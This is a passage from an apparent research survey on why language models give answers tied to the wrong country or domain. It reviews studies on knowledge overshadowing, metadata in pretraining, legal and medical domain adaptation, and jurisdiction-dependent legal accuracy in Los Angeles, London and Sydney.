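Unlike in the census example, naming the place doesn't always lead real models to the local answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country stated, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were the American answer.

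Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, reproduced this kind of error by training models from scratch on pairs of artificial statements. The two statements in a pair shared most of their tokens but had different answers, like two questions about the census that differ only in the name of the country. One statement appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then gave the models the rarer statement and recorded how often they produced the answer to the more common one.

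The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency ratio:

$$R=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here $R$ is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gives that answer where it is correct. $P$ is the frequency ratio, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Raising the frequency ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore does as much harm as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also increased when the part that distinguished the two statements was short compared with the text they shared. If the same is true of real questions, a model is more likely to overlook a single mention of Kenya in a long message than in a short one.

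Zhang and colleagues found that larger models made more of these errors, whereas Veselovsky and colleagues found that larger models depended less on an explicit mention of the country. It isn't clear why these findings differ. The artificial experiments used models with up to 13 billion parameters and fewer than 20 million tokens of text, which may be too little for the result to carry over to ordinary pretraining.

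Ordinary questions also provide some evidence that models favour more popular answers, but it is weak. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in 40–70% of wrong answers, the person or thing the model named was more popular than the correct one. The figure might be around half even if popularity played no part.

### Labelling the training text by place

Developers usually train models on the text of web pages without the addresses, so a model has to infer where the text came from. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether keeping that information would help a model attach facts to places. They used English-language news articles from countries in Africa, America, Asia and Europe. They trained one set of models with each article's web address, country and continent above its headline, and another set without these labels. Everything else was the same, including the articles and the amount of training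 (41.9 billion tokens per model).

LocalNewsQA, built to test the models, is a set of 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries. Most name the country, but the 1,700 that matter here don't. Each of those is paired with two countries and has a different right answer for each. One asks which department news reports usually cite for census figures, and its options include Sri Lanka's Department of Census and Statistics and India's Office of the Registrar General. GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, software checked the answers against web sources, and three people reviewed a sample of the final set. The reviewers saw 50 questions that don't name the country and accepted 46 of them.

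The researchers asked a model each question twice, once for each country, and counted a correct switch if the model scored the right country's answer above the other country's both times. This is easier than getting both questions right, because a switch counts even if the model scores a third option above both local answers.

| Condition | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
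| No country in the prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Country in the prompt only | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| Country in the prompt and labels in training | 7.78% | 24.13% |

Training with labels raised correct switching by 1.74 percentage points in the smaller model and 2.77 in the larger one. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the gain grew with model size. The relative gain, however, fell from 29% to 13%.

Both gains are small compared with the effect of naming the country in the prompt, which raised the larger model's score from 0% to 21.36% without any labels in training. The zeros are by design, since a model that gets the same prompt twice can't switch its answer, but they show that training labels don't help if the prompt doesn't include the user's location. Going from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters also added about 15 points. Size may not explain all of that gain, because only the larger model's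 prompt included an instruction to answer for the named country, "not a different country".

Even the best score is low, since a program that tossed a coin for each prompt would switch correctly 25% of the time. The trained models probably do worse than that because they tend to keep the same preference whichever country the prompt names.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report larger gains of 6.7 and 9.2 points in ordinary accuracy on these questions. These gains are for models that had labels in both training and the prompt, relative to models that had neither, so they include the benefit of naming the country.

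Other companies' small models, which lacked this special training, had mixed results on the same test. Naming the country raised correct switching by 25.3 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, about as much as in the best labelled model, but by only 3.6 points in the newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

The web address was the most useful label. On its own, it gave nearly all of the improvement in perplexity that the full set of labels gave, presumably because addresses often reveal the country (about 43% contained a country code). But labels could not make up for missing text. When the researchers left out one continent's articles, perplexity on that continent's news rose with or without labels. A label can help a model tell Kenyan facts from British ones only if those facts were in its training text.

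The researchers trained only one model for most conditions, so some of the difference between 6.04% and 7.78% could be luck. These models are also tiny by current standards. Nobody has published the same comparison at 70 billion parameters or more, where models may already infer a text's origin well enough that labels add nothing.

### Answering from the pattern of the sentence

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern University and Meta found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) that a model can also learn to answer from a question's grammar rather than its subject matter. They studied *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. If most geography questions in the training text follow one template, the template becomes a sign that a question is about geography.

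The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 short statements based on Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own template. The wording was deliberately bland, along the lines of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then changed the wording in various ways and measured how often the models still completed the statements correctly. They also tried each fact in a template for another type of fact.

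| Change to the prompt | 1B, own template | 1B, another type's template | 13B, own template | 13B, another type's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with new grammar | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same, but putting the original fact into another type's template cut accuracy by about half. If the models had simply memorised that Paris goes with France, the template should not have mattered so much.

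In the study's best-known example, a model answered "France" to the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" But with random words, the models in the table were right only 13–24% of the time, so grammar alone was rarely enough. This result is weaker than Zewe's account in MIT News, which said that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense.

The fine-tuning also made the shortcut unusually useful. The wording was so bland that the template was almost the only clue to which fact about Paris was needed, so learning to use it was sensible. The experiment shows that models can learn a link between template and fact, and that this link can outweigh the meaning of the words. It doesn't show how often ordinary training, where sentences are more varied, produces such links.

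Shaib and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in models without this special training, using tasks such as judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. When the instructions were reworded with synonyms, OLMo 2's accuracy was 85% on templates they classed as familiar and 48% on the others, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. However, they classed a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a near copy of it, so some of the gap would appear even if familiarity had no effect. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether its training included these templates. They didn't test any models that reason before answering.

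Grammar could affect the answer to a local question like any other clue, by changing how much weight the model gives each place. If American legal help pages tend to phrase the deposit question one way, a tenant in Manchester who uses the same phrasing would be more likely to get the American answer. Shaib and colleagues did not test this, since none of their experiments changed the country whose rules applied.

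## What training on legal or medical text changes

If a model does worse on text that was rare in its training data, an obvious remedy is to train it on more of that text. Developers have tried this in law and medicine since at least 2019, with uneven results. Small models from 2020 and 2021 often improved with specialised training. Generalist models already trained on much of the medical literature improve less reliably, although some recent work in Portuguese and German still finds a benefit.

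### Why early legal models gained so little

The first attempts to improve language models by training them on legal text achieved little. Researchers had reason to expect more, because contracts and judgments read differently from newspapers. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) lists several of these attempts. One team trained a model on a company's private collection of legal agreements and gained less than one F1 point. Another trained RoBERTa on 1.6 million court cases, and its score on American bar exam questions rose only from 32.8% to 36.1%.

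Zheng and colleagues suspected that the tests were either too easy or too unlike the text the models had trained on, so they built a harder test from court judgments. Another possible explanation is that legal language is less distinctive than lawyers believe.

American judges often follow a citation to an earlier case with a short note in brackets, which begins "holding that" and states the rule the earlier court applied to its facts. In the CaseHOLD test, this note is removed from a passage and the model must pick it from five candidates. In one question, the passage concerns restaurants that used another restaurant's name without permission. The right answer describes a company accused of registering a name confusingly close to a rival's trademark, and the wrong ones include a dispute over insurance that was never bought. The wrong answers are real notes from other citations, chosen because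 their wording resembles that of the right answer. The test has 53,137 questions. A law student scored 94% on a pilot version.

The researchers compared versions of BERT with 110 million parameters. They trained one version on general text for twice the usual time, to check that any benefit came from legal text and not just from more training. Another started from ordinary BERT and then trained on American court decisions. A third trained only on court decisions, with a vocabulary built from them. The collection held about 3.4 million federal and state court decisions, a tenth of which the researchers kept back to make the test. They then fine-tuned every version on each task and measured performance with F1 scores.

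| Task | General text | General text, twice as long | General, then legal text | Legal text and vocabulary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot sentences that overrule an earlier case | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.4 |
| Spot potentially unfair terms in consumer contracts | 72.2 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| CaseHOLD | 61.3 | 62.3 | 68.0 | 69.5 |

On CaseHOLD, the model trained entirely on legal text beat a general model with equal training by 7.2 points. Most of that gain did not depend on the legal vocabulary, since the version that kept BERT's vocabulary gained 5.7 points. Judges who overrule a case tend to use words such as "overrule" or "disapprove", so identifying overrulings is easy and left only 4.2 points to gain. On consumer contracts, training BERT further on court decisions worked less well than training it further on general text.

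Zheng and colleagues also proposed a way to tell in advance which tasks would benefit. Their domain specificity score compares the losses of the general and legal models on the task's answers, after pretraining but before fine-tuning:

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_{\text{general}}(x_i)-\ell_{\text{legal}}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a model's loss on example $x_i$. A positive score means that legal pretraining has already raised the probability the model assigns to the right answers. The scores were −0.085 for contract terms, −0.028 for overruling and 0.084 for CaseHOLD. Adding legal text to BERT's training changed its performance on these tasks by −2.3, 0.5 and 5.7 points respectively, so tasks with higher scores benefited more.

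This supports the weak form of the claim only slightly, because three tasks can easily fall into the expected order by luck. The score also reflects how much legal training has already helped on the same task, so it is not an independent measure of resemblance. Within CaseHOLD, giving more weight to the questions with the highest scores raised the legal model's advantage only from 5.9 to 6.7 points. The researchers attribute the small increase to the narrow range of scores among the questions.

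The number of labelled examples mattered more. The legal model led by 17.6 points when fine-tuned on a single example and by about 6 when fine-tuned on the full set. Legal pretraining therefore partly substitutes for labelled examples, which are expensive in law because lawyers have to write them.

It is less clear what the model learned from those decisions. Its training text contained none of the judgments used to make the questions, but other judgments cite many of the same cases and describe them in similar terms, so some of the gain may come from memorized associations between key words and holdings. The legal training also introduced some errors. The legal model was right and the general model wrong on 13% of questions, while the reverse was true on 7%.

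### Training from scratch on biomedical papers

In 2020, developers usually made a biomedical model by taking BERT, which was trained on general text, and continuing its training on research papers. They assumed that the general text could only help. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) argued in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* that this assumption holds when a field has little text of its own. Biomedicine has plenty, since PubMed, the main index of its research papers, then held over 30 million abstracts and was growing by more than a million a year.

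Starting from BERT also meant keeping BERT's vocabulary, which came from Wikipedia and books. A model splits any word outside its vocabulary into pieces. BERT had "diabetes" and "insulin" whole, but it split other common medical terms into fragments that mean nothing in medicine:

| Term | What it is | How BERT splits it |
|---|---|---|
| lymphoma | a cancer | l-ym-ph-oma |
| naloxone | a drug that reverses opioid overdoses | na-lo-xon-e |
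| acetyltransferase | a type of enzyme | ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e |

A model with this vocabulary has to use some of its training to learn that "na-lo-xon-e" is a single drug. Gu and colleagues add that continued training may never fully undo a poor starting point, because a neural network's final weights depend partly on its initial ones. Their model, PubMedBERT, was trained only on biomedical text, and its vocabulary included all three words whole. It outperformed models that had started from general text on a collection of 13 biomedical datasets.

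Hospital notes were deliberately left out of that collection. Models trained on them did about as poorly as ordinary BERT on tasks drawn from research papers. Unlike papers, which are edited, hospital notes may contain grammatical errors and undefined abbreviations.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that a model with 770 million parameters, trained only on clinical notes, generally outperformed general models of the same family on tasks based on such notes. When judging whether a doctor's statement follows from a line in a patient's record, it scored 87.2%, against 84.9% for a general model of the same size and 86.9% for one with 3 billion parameters. At finding answers in radiology reports, it had the highest F1 score (74.5, against 70.0 and 72.9), though the largest model picked out exactly the right words slightly more often. However, the tests used notes from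 the same database as the training text, so some of the gain may not carry over to another hospital.

All these models are tiny and old by current standards. They also needed fine-tuning for each task, whereas people now mostly ask a general-purpose model directly.

### Ten medical models against their starting models

By 2024, developers usually built medical language models by taking an open generalist model, such as Llama, and continuing its training on medical text. They typically reported that this improved exam scores. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared each of ten such models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the exact model it started from.

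Small details of a prompt can change a model's score, so the researchers searched for the best prompt for each model separately. They counted a win or a loss only if the difference was statistically significant. Some questions tested medical knowledge, as in a licensing exam, and others were about real clinical notes. The table gives the share of comparisons that the medical model won, tied or lost. The knowledge rows leave out three models whose medical training had included the practice questions for those tests.

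| Questions about | Help given | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | Fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

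The most striking result is the 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes with three examples in the prompt, but it is based on only 30 comparisons (ten models on three tests). The notes in the other five tests were too long to fit three examples in the prompt. In two of the three tests, the model has to identify what an abbreviation in a note stands for.

The form of the answers also contributed to the losses. In these results, an answer counted as wrong unless it matched exactly one of the options, even if a doctor could have understood it. When the researchers forced every model to choose one of the options, losses in the same 30 comparisons fell to 43.3% and wins rose to 33.3%. With no examples in the prompt, the medical models then won slightly more often than they lost on clinical notes. So the extra training seems to have made some models worse at following instructions, which is a separate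 problem from knowing less medicine. Even when models had to choose an option, the extra training brought no consistent benefit.

After fine-tuning, the medical models had an average advantage of only 1.6 percentage points on knowledge questions. Medical models built on the newer Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on older models.

Jeong and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have found larger gains. When they chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty, that model's win rate on knowledge questions, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. For one pair of models, the best prompts differed mainly in whether asterisks or hash signs marked the word "Question".

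These results are not strong evidence against the idea that models do best on familiar text. Almost all the medical models trained mainly on PubMed papers, which common collections of general training text already include. For knowledge questions, the extra training probably repeated much of what the models had seen. For clinical notes, it was the wrong kind of medical text, the reverse of a mismatch PubMedBERT's developers had found. The results don't show how training on a large new collection of hospital notes would affect a current model. The tests also left out open-ended work such as writing discharge instructions, where medical training might help more.

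### Gains on Brazilian exams

Specialised training did help in a study of Portuguese. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) took four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and gave each size 58.7 billion tokens of further training. They trained one version of each size on a single pass through a broad sample of Portuguese web pages, and others on seven passes through only the legal, medical or accounting pages from that sample.

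The tests were exams that Brazilian lawyers, accountants and foreign-trained doctors must pass. The specialised models did better than those trained on general Portuguese pages at every size and in all three fields. The largest legal model reached its best result after 12.6 billion tokens, using 4.3 times less computing than its general counterpart needed. The smallest model used only 1.6 times less. Larger models benefited more from specialising, although the researchers had expected them to benefit less because they have room to learn everything.

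The researchers also considered whether their filter had simply picked better-written pages. If so, the specialised models should have done better on other subjects too, but they did worse on general exams in Portuguese.

These results look much better than those for the ten medical models for several reasons. Both versions received extra training in Portuguese, whereas Jeong and colleagues compared extra training with none. Portuguese is also scarcer than English in open training collections, so the starting model probably had more to learn. And because a bar exam in Brazil tests Brazilian law, some of the benefit may have come from local facts rather than greater skill with legal language.

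The measure matters as well. Malaquias Junior and colleagues report perplexity on the letter of the right answer, which for a single question is

$$\text{perplexity}=\frac{1}{P(\text{correct letter})}$$

and they average this over the exam. A model that raises its probability on the right letter from 60% to 80% improves from 1.67 to 1.25 without changing a single answer. A question on which the right letter gets 1% contributes 100 to the total, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. A specialised model could therefore win by being less certain when it is wrong. That is worth having, but it doesn't mean more candidates' questions answered correctly.

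*Juru* (2024) describes a Brazilian legal model built on Sabiá-2 Small, a general-purpose Portuguese model. Its accuracy on law exams peaked at 72.0% after 3.78 billion tokens of legal training. On exams in other subjects, including medicine and accounting, accuracy was highest before any legal training, at 68.8%.

### Sounding like a doctor before knowing more medicine

Most of these studies test a model only with multiple-choice questions, or only at the end of training. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) tracks eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, as they train on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. At 18 points during training, the researchers measured each model's accuracy on German multiple-choice questions and had it write free answers to 216 medical prompts. They used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each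 answer was preferable to one the same model gave before the German training.

For each measure, the researchers fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, and calculated how many training tokens it took to reach 90% of the total gain. The median was 1.7 billion for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy.

To find out what the judge was rewarding, the researchers had it score separate qualities. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training. The mix of words in the answers, measured without a judge, also settled early, after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. A model can thus pick up the style of German medical writing before it has learned most of the medicine it will learn. A developer who stopped training when the answers no longer seemed to improve would miss later gains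 in accuracy.

The size of the delay is uncertain. Two of the eight accuracy curves didn't level off clearly enough to use. Five of the remaining six models improved faster in preference than in accuracy (p = 0.06). If there were no difference in speed, a gap at least this consistent would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Doll and colleagues call it a tendency rather than a precise measurement.

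The gap also looks smaller when measured by how much the model has learned. If gains follow the curve $G(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, where $t$ is the amount of training, $G$ the final gain and $\tau$ a constant, a model that needs 3.5 billion tokens to reach 90% of its final factual gain has about two-thirds of that final gain by 1.7 billion, though at that point it still sounds better than it is.

The smallest Qwen2.5 was slightly less accurate after the training, and the judge slightly preferred the original version of the largest Qwen3. On a separate set of health conversations, scored against criteria that doctors had written, only two of the eight models did better than their original versions. These two also had the clearest gains in multiple-choice accuracy. All eight models belong to one family, most of the test material was translated from English, and no doctor checked the judge's verdicts.

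### A privacy tool that fell from 86% to 42%

A model can score much lower on legal text than on medical text for reasons that have little to do with either domain. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a model that marks names, addresses and other personal details so that software can black them out. An early version scored 86.4% on 746 documents used during development, most of them clinical. It scored 42.5% on 200 passages from 20 new judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, half of Graehl's 85% target.

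The model's training text included cases from the same court as well as medical records, so the drop in performance doesn't show that a model trained on medical records can't handle law. One difference was in the labels. Graehl had converted the older court documents' labels from another project's scheme, while annotators labelled the new judgments directly in the new scheme. Graehl suspects that this mismatch explains more of the drop than the new type of document or a shortage of training data, but did not test the explanations separately.

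Such a mismatch lowers the score considerably because the model has to mark exactly the right characters and give them the right type. In another of Graehl's experiments, a language model marked "Amara Bell" as one name where the reference marked "Amara" and "Bell" separately, a difference that wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the name blacked out. Across 61 English documents, that model scored 78.0% when its marks had to match exactly, but 97.2% when the score counted correctly marked characters.

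The two scores therefore don't measure how different medicine and law are. The first score also came from documents that Graehl had examined repeatedly while developing the tool, and it covered only 16 types of personal detail.

A later version was trained on much more varied text, labelled directly in the new scheme. When both versions marked the same varied sentences in 20 languages, the later one scored 73.2% and the earlier one 52.5%. This is consistent with Graehl's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the later version also had more training.

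Part of the failure was probably concept shift, where the correct label for the same name in the same sentence changes with the labelling scheme. A project's labelling rules are a kind of local context, and a model can't infer them from the text alone.

### How legal and medical text differ

In both fields, the easiest text to collect is not always the text people work with. Millions of American court decisions are public, and they resemble what a litigator reads every day, but the CaseHOLD study found that they are a poorer match for consumer contracts. Labelled legal examples are also scarce, partly because companies that pay lawyers to produce them often keep them private.

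Medicine has a similar but more severe problem. Research papers are plentiful, but hospital notes contain private information about patients. The notes used in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* totaled only about 2 billion tokens, so training required more than 15 passes over them. Trained models can also be hard to share because they might reproduce details from a patient's record. One team trained models with billions of parameters on notes from the University of Florida's health system but did not release them.

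The balance can also differ from one language to another. Malaquias Junior and colleagues used software to score Portuguese web pages from 0 to 5 on how closely they related to law, medicine or accounting. They could fill the legal collection with pages scoring above 3, but to collect the same amount of medical text, they had to accept anything above 1.4. Much of the medical training text was therefore only loosely medical, but the models trained on it still improved.

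Medical and legal vocabulary cause different difficulties. Medicine has many long technical names, and its notes add abbreviations. Law has rare words too. Nguyen and Nguyen (2021), in *Sublanguage*, built a vocabulary from American court cases and found that it shared fewer than half its entries with BERT's, which split "contravention" into three pieces. But many legal terms, such as "holding" and "consideration", are everyday words with a special meaning in court, so a model may have them whole in its vocabulary and still misread them. The full stops in legal citations such as "85 N.Y.2d 20" can also look like the ends of sentences, and Zheng and colleagues wrote special rules to stop their software from splitting citations there.

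Legal text varies by place much more than medical text does, and this is the most important difference between them for local questions. Naloxone acts on the body in the same way in Ohio and in Kenya, so a model can learn facts from a paper written in one place that are also true in the other. Some medical questions do depend on local rules, such as whether a pharmacist may sell naloxone without a prescription. In law, this dependence is far more common. A court decision about a landlord's duties states the law of one state or country, and a court elsewhere may have decided the opposite.

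Knowledge of legal language seems to transfer between countries better than knowledge of legal rules. Nguyen and Nguyen trained their model, BERTLaw, on American cases and tested it on bar exam questions about Japanese civil law, which Japan's Ministry of Justice had translated into English. It answered 81 of 112 correctly, compared with 63 for ordinary BERT. The test was small and they ran it only once, though BERTLaw also led by almost four percentage points on a larger set of practice questions. The American cases can't have taught it Japan's rules, which both models learned from the Japanese civil code and past exam questions during fine-tuning, but they presumably helped BERTLaw read that material.

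The same distinction limits what CaseHOLD can show. Its training collection combined decisions from every American state, and the test doesn't measure whether a model knows which state's rule applies to a set of facts. Training on more text of this kind could make a model much better at understanding judgments but leave it just as likely to give a Brooklyn tenant the deadline that applies in California.

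## Answers that depend on the jurisdiction or the hospital

Researchers have tested how well models know the law of a particular place by posing the same legal problems in several cities, so that the field of law stays the same and only the local rules change. In medicine, they have similarly used one model to predict what will happen to patients at several hospitals.

### The same legal problems in three cities

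To compare how well a model knows different legal systems, *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) uses functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts with a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it. For example, a tenant whose landlord won't return the deposit has much the same problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Testing the model on every statute in California and every statute in New South Wales wouldn't work, because the two collections differ in size and subject matter.

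The researchers took 100 problems from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help, split evenly between housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They shortened each post to a few sentences and removed words that gave away the place, such as "DMV", an American vehicle licensing office. They then set every problem in each of the three cities and gave each version to three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision that supported its answer, and summarise that provision.

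Because models' responses often vary, the researchers asked each question ten times and kept the most common response. Two qualified lawyers then looked up the cited provisions and checked the summaries against them. They called an error minor if the summary was still right in most essential respects, and major otherwise. The table shows the results for 300 responses per city.

| City | Minor error | Major error | Any error | Model said no law applied |
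|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 21% | 24% | 45% | 9% |
| London | 17% | 37% | 55% | 10% |
| Sydney | 15% | 46% | 61% | 10% |

Major errors were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. GPT-4o's rate of major errors rose from 13% for Los Angeles to 40% for London and 38% for Sydney. The "no law" responses, most of which came from Gemini, count as error-free even if they were wrong. Leaving them out raises the overall error rates for Los Angeles, London and Sydney to 50%, 61% and 68%, but doesn't change the order.

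Some of the minor errors would not have mattered to a user. In one response for Los Angeles, the model correctly said that a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection of the California Civil Code. In one major error, a model was asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before the final court date. It cited a real provision but said that it allows the court to issue an arrest warrant, when it actually lets an offender whose parole has been revoked apply to the Supreme Court. Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist.

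The lawyers marked the citation and the summary rather than the answer, so these figures don't measure the share of users who would get bad advice. They did check that each answer addressed the question and that the summary supported the answer, and found a problem in only 22 of the 900 responses. A model can still give the right deadline but cite the wrong provision for it, and how much that matters depends on the user. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority behind it supports it in the relevant place and at the relevant date.

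That 2026 paper is mostly about court filings, and a tenant who only wants to know how long to wait could tolerate a wrong subsection.

### Federal law and state law in Sydney

Sydney's poor result does not mean that the models were equally weak on all Australian law. The error rates, minor and major together, varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
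| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

The models did about as well on employment questions for Sydney as for Los Angeles. For Sydney, they most often cited the Fair Work Act, a federal law that covers employment across Australia, and 39% of the 33 responses that cited it contained an error. But states set tenancy law, and all 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales contained an error. The models seem to have learned the national rules much better than the state's.

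Each percentage in the table comes from 75 responses to only 25 problems, each answered by three models, so a few awkward problems could move a figure by several points. The difference between the two Australian statutes is too large to explain this way, but part of it may come from how the statutes are written, because a long act with many similar sections is easier to cite wrongly.

### Why the study cannot identify the cause

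Curran and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text about the laws of smaller places, which would fit the earlier finding that models do poorly on facts that appear on few pages. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, so more law firm websites and blog posts probably discuss California's laws. But the researchers say they did not try to establish a cause. The companies that built the models keep their training data private, so outsiders could not count the pages about each statute.

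Population is also a rough substitute for that count. England and Wales have more people than California, but the models did worse on London than on Los Angeles.

How a place organises its law could matter too. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. A question about child custody in Los Angeles usually leads to the California Family Code, while in London it could lead to any of several acts. This might help explain why the models did best on Los Angeles, but not why they did worse on Sydney than on London.

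The problems may also favour Los Angeles. The researchers had to remove terms such as "DMV", which suggests that many of the posters were American. Functionalism depends on the problem being the same everywhere, but a problem that arises under American law may fit another country's law less neatly.

A direct test would count the training documents relevant to a statute and then train a model without them, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia. An open model with public training data would make this possible.

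### Differences within American federal law

An older study avoids some of these difficulties by staying within one country and one language. The United States divides its federal appeals courts into regional circuits, and a circuit's decisions bind only the lower federal courts in its region. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about randomly chosen federal cases, with questions ranging from whether a case existed to what the court had decided.

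GPT-4 gave false answers at least 58% of the time, and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. The models did better on newer cases, better-known cases and cases from more prominent jurisdictions, and their knowledge differed between circuits. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The pattern is more useful because it shows that accuracy can vary by region even within one language and legal tradition. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, since circuits also hear different kinds of cases.

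Dahl and colleagues worried that if a model is more accurate on California law than on Wyoming law, every legal product built on it might have the same bias.

### What newer models do

Newer models produce fewer false citations, although progress has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft American legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, meaning that the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

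Obscure cases do not fully explain that rise. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations from other sources. The median for cases cited by GPT-4o was as low as 105, yet GPT-4o had the lowest error rate. The study also counts only the crudest errors, so it would miss a real case that the model described incorrectly.

For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the references in models' answers to the written part of the exam. Of the references to precedents, 66.9% were false, compared with 14.8% of those to statutes. The long-tail explanation would predict this gap, because a statute probably appears in far more textbooks and web pages than any one precedent does. But some of the prompts also included the relevant law, which may have helped with the statutes.

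The best model for questions about a country's law can come from abroad. *DLawBench* (2026) ranks models on simulated legal consultations, and the American model GPT-5.5 came first on Chinese law. It scored 0.612 for resolving the facts and legal issues, ahead of the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, at 0.500. GPT-5.5's general ability may make up for less training on local text, or its training data may have included plenty of Chinese law.

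Current models still have to guess the country when the user leaves it out. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, 60 short topics such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of their English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their Chinese responses. Models from both countries showed the same tendency.

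Requiring one answer made the problem worse. Without that requirement, responses in English often compared several countries or stayed general. Wang and Suresh also recorded only which country a response assumed, so their study doesn't show whether the models got that country's rules right.

### With and without the text of the law

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-city comparison on current models with web search switched on and off. The closest study covers American states and uses models from 2024. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions about each state's unemployment insurance law. The correct answers came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile every year. The models answered either from memory or with five passages of state law retrieved by software.

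Retrieval raised average accuracy from 54% to 66% and average F1 score from 0.48 to 0.67. F1 rose by only 0.05 for California but by 0.30 for Idaho. States with smaller populations tended to gain more (a correlation of −0.40 between population and gain), which would be expected if the models had learned more about larger states in training.

The scores without retrieval fit that explanation less well. Mississippi had the highest, at 0.59, and neighbouring Louisiana had the lowest, at 0.32. F1 also depends on how readily a model answers yes. Without retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Flash identified only 11% of the provisions that states had, because it answered no to almost everything. Some of the apparent gain in knowledge may be a change in how readily the model answers yes.

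Retrieval has improved since then. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool built for statutes reached 92% on a later version of the test. Local law is hard for people too, and the 92% figure accounts for 135 provisions that the government's lawyers had missed.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 300 questions about tenancy law in New South Wales. Given retrieved legal material, the model answered 82.3% correctly. The questions and marking differ from those in the three-city study, so the two results are not directly comparable. Despite this accuracy, two legal experts found that 20.7% of the responses had a serious fault, such as relying on another jurisdiction's law or stating a deadline without support. Checking that the retrieved material applied to the right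 place, type of tenancy and topic reduced that share to 15.7%, while accuracy hardly changed.

### One model in four hospitals

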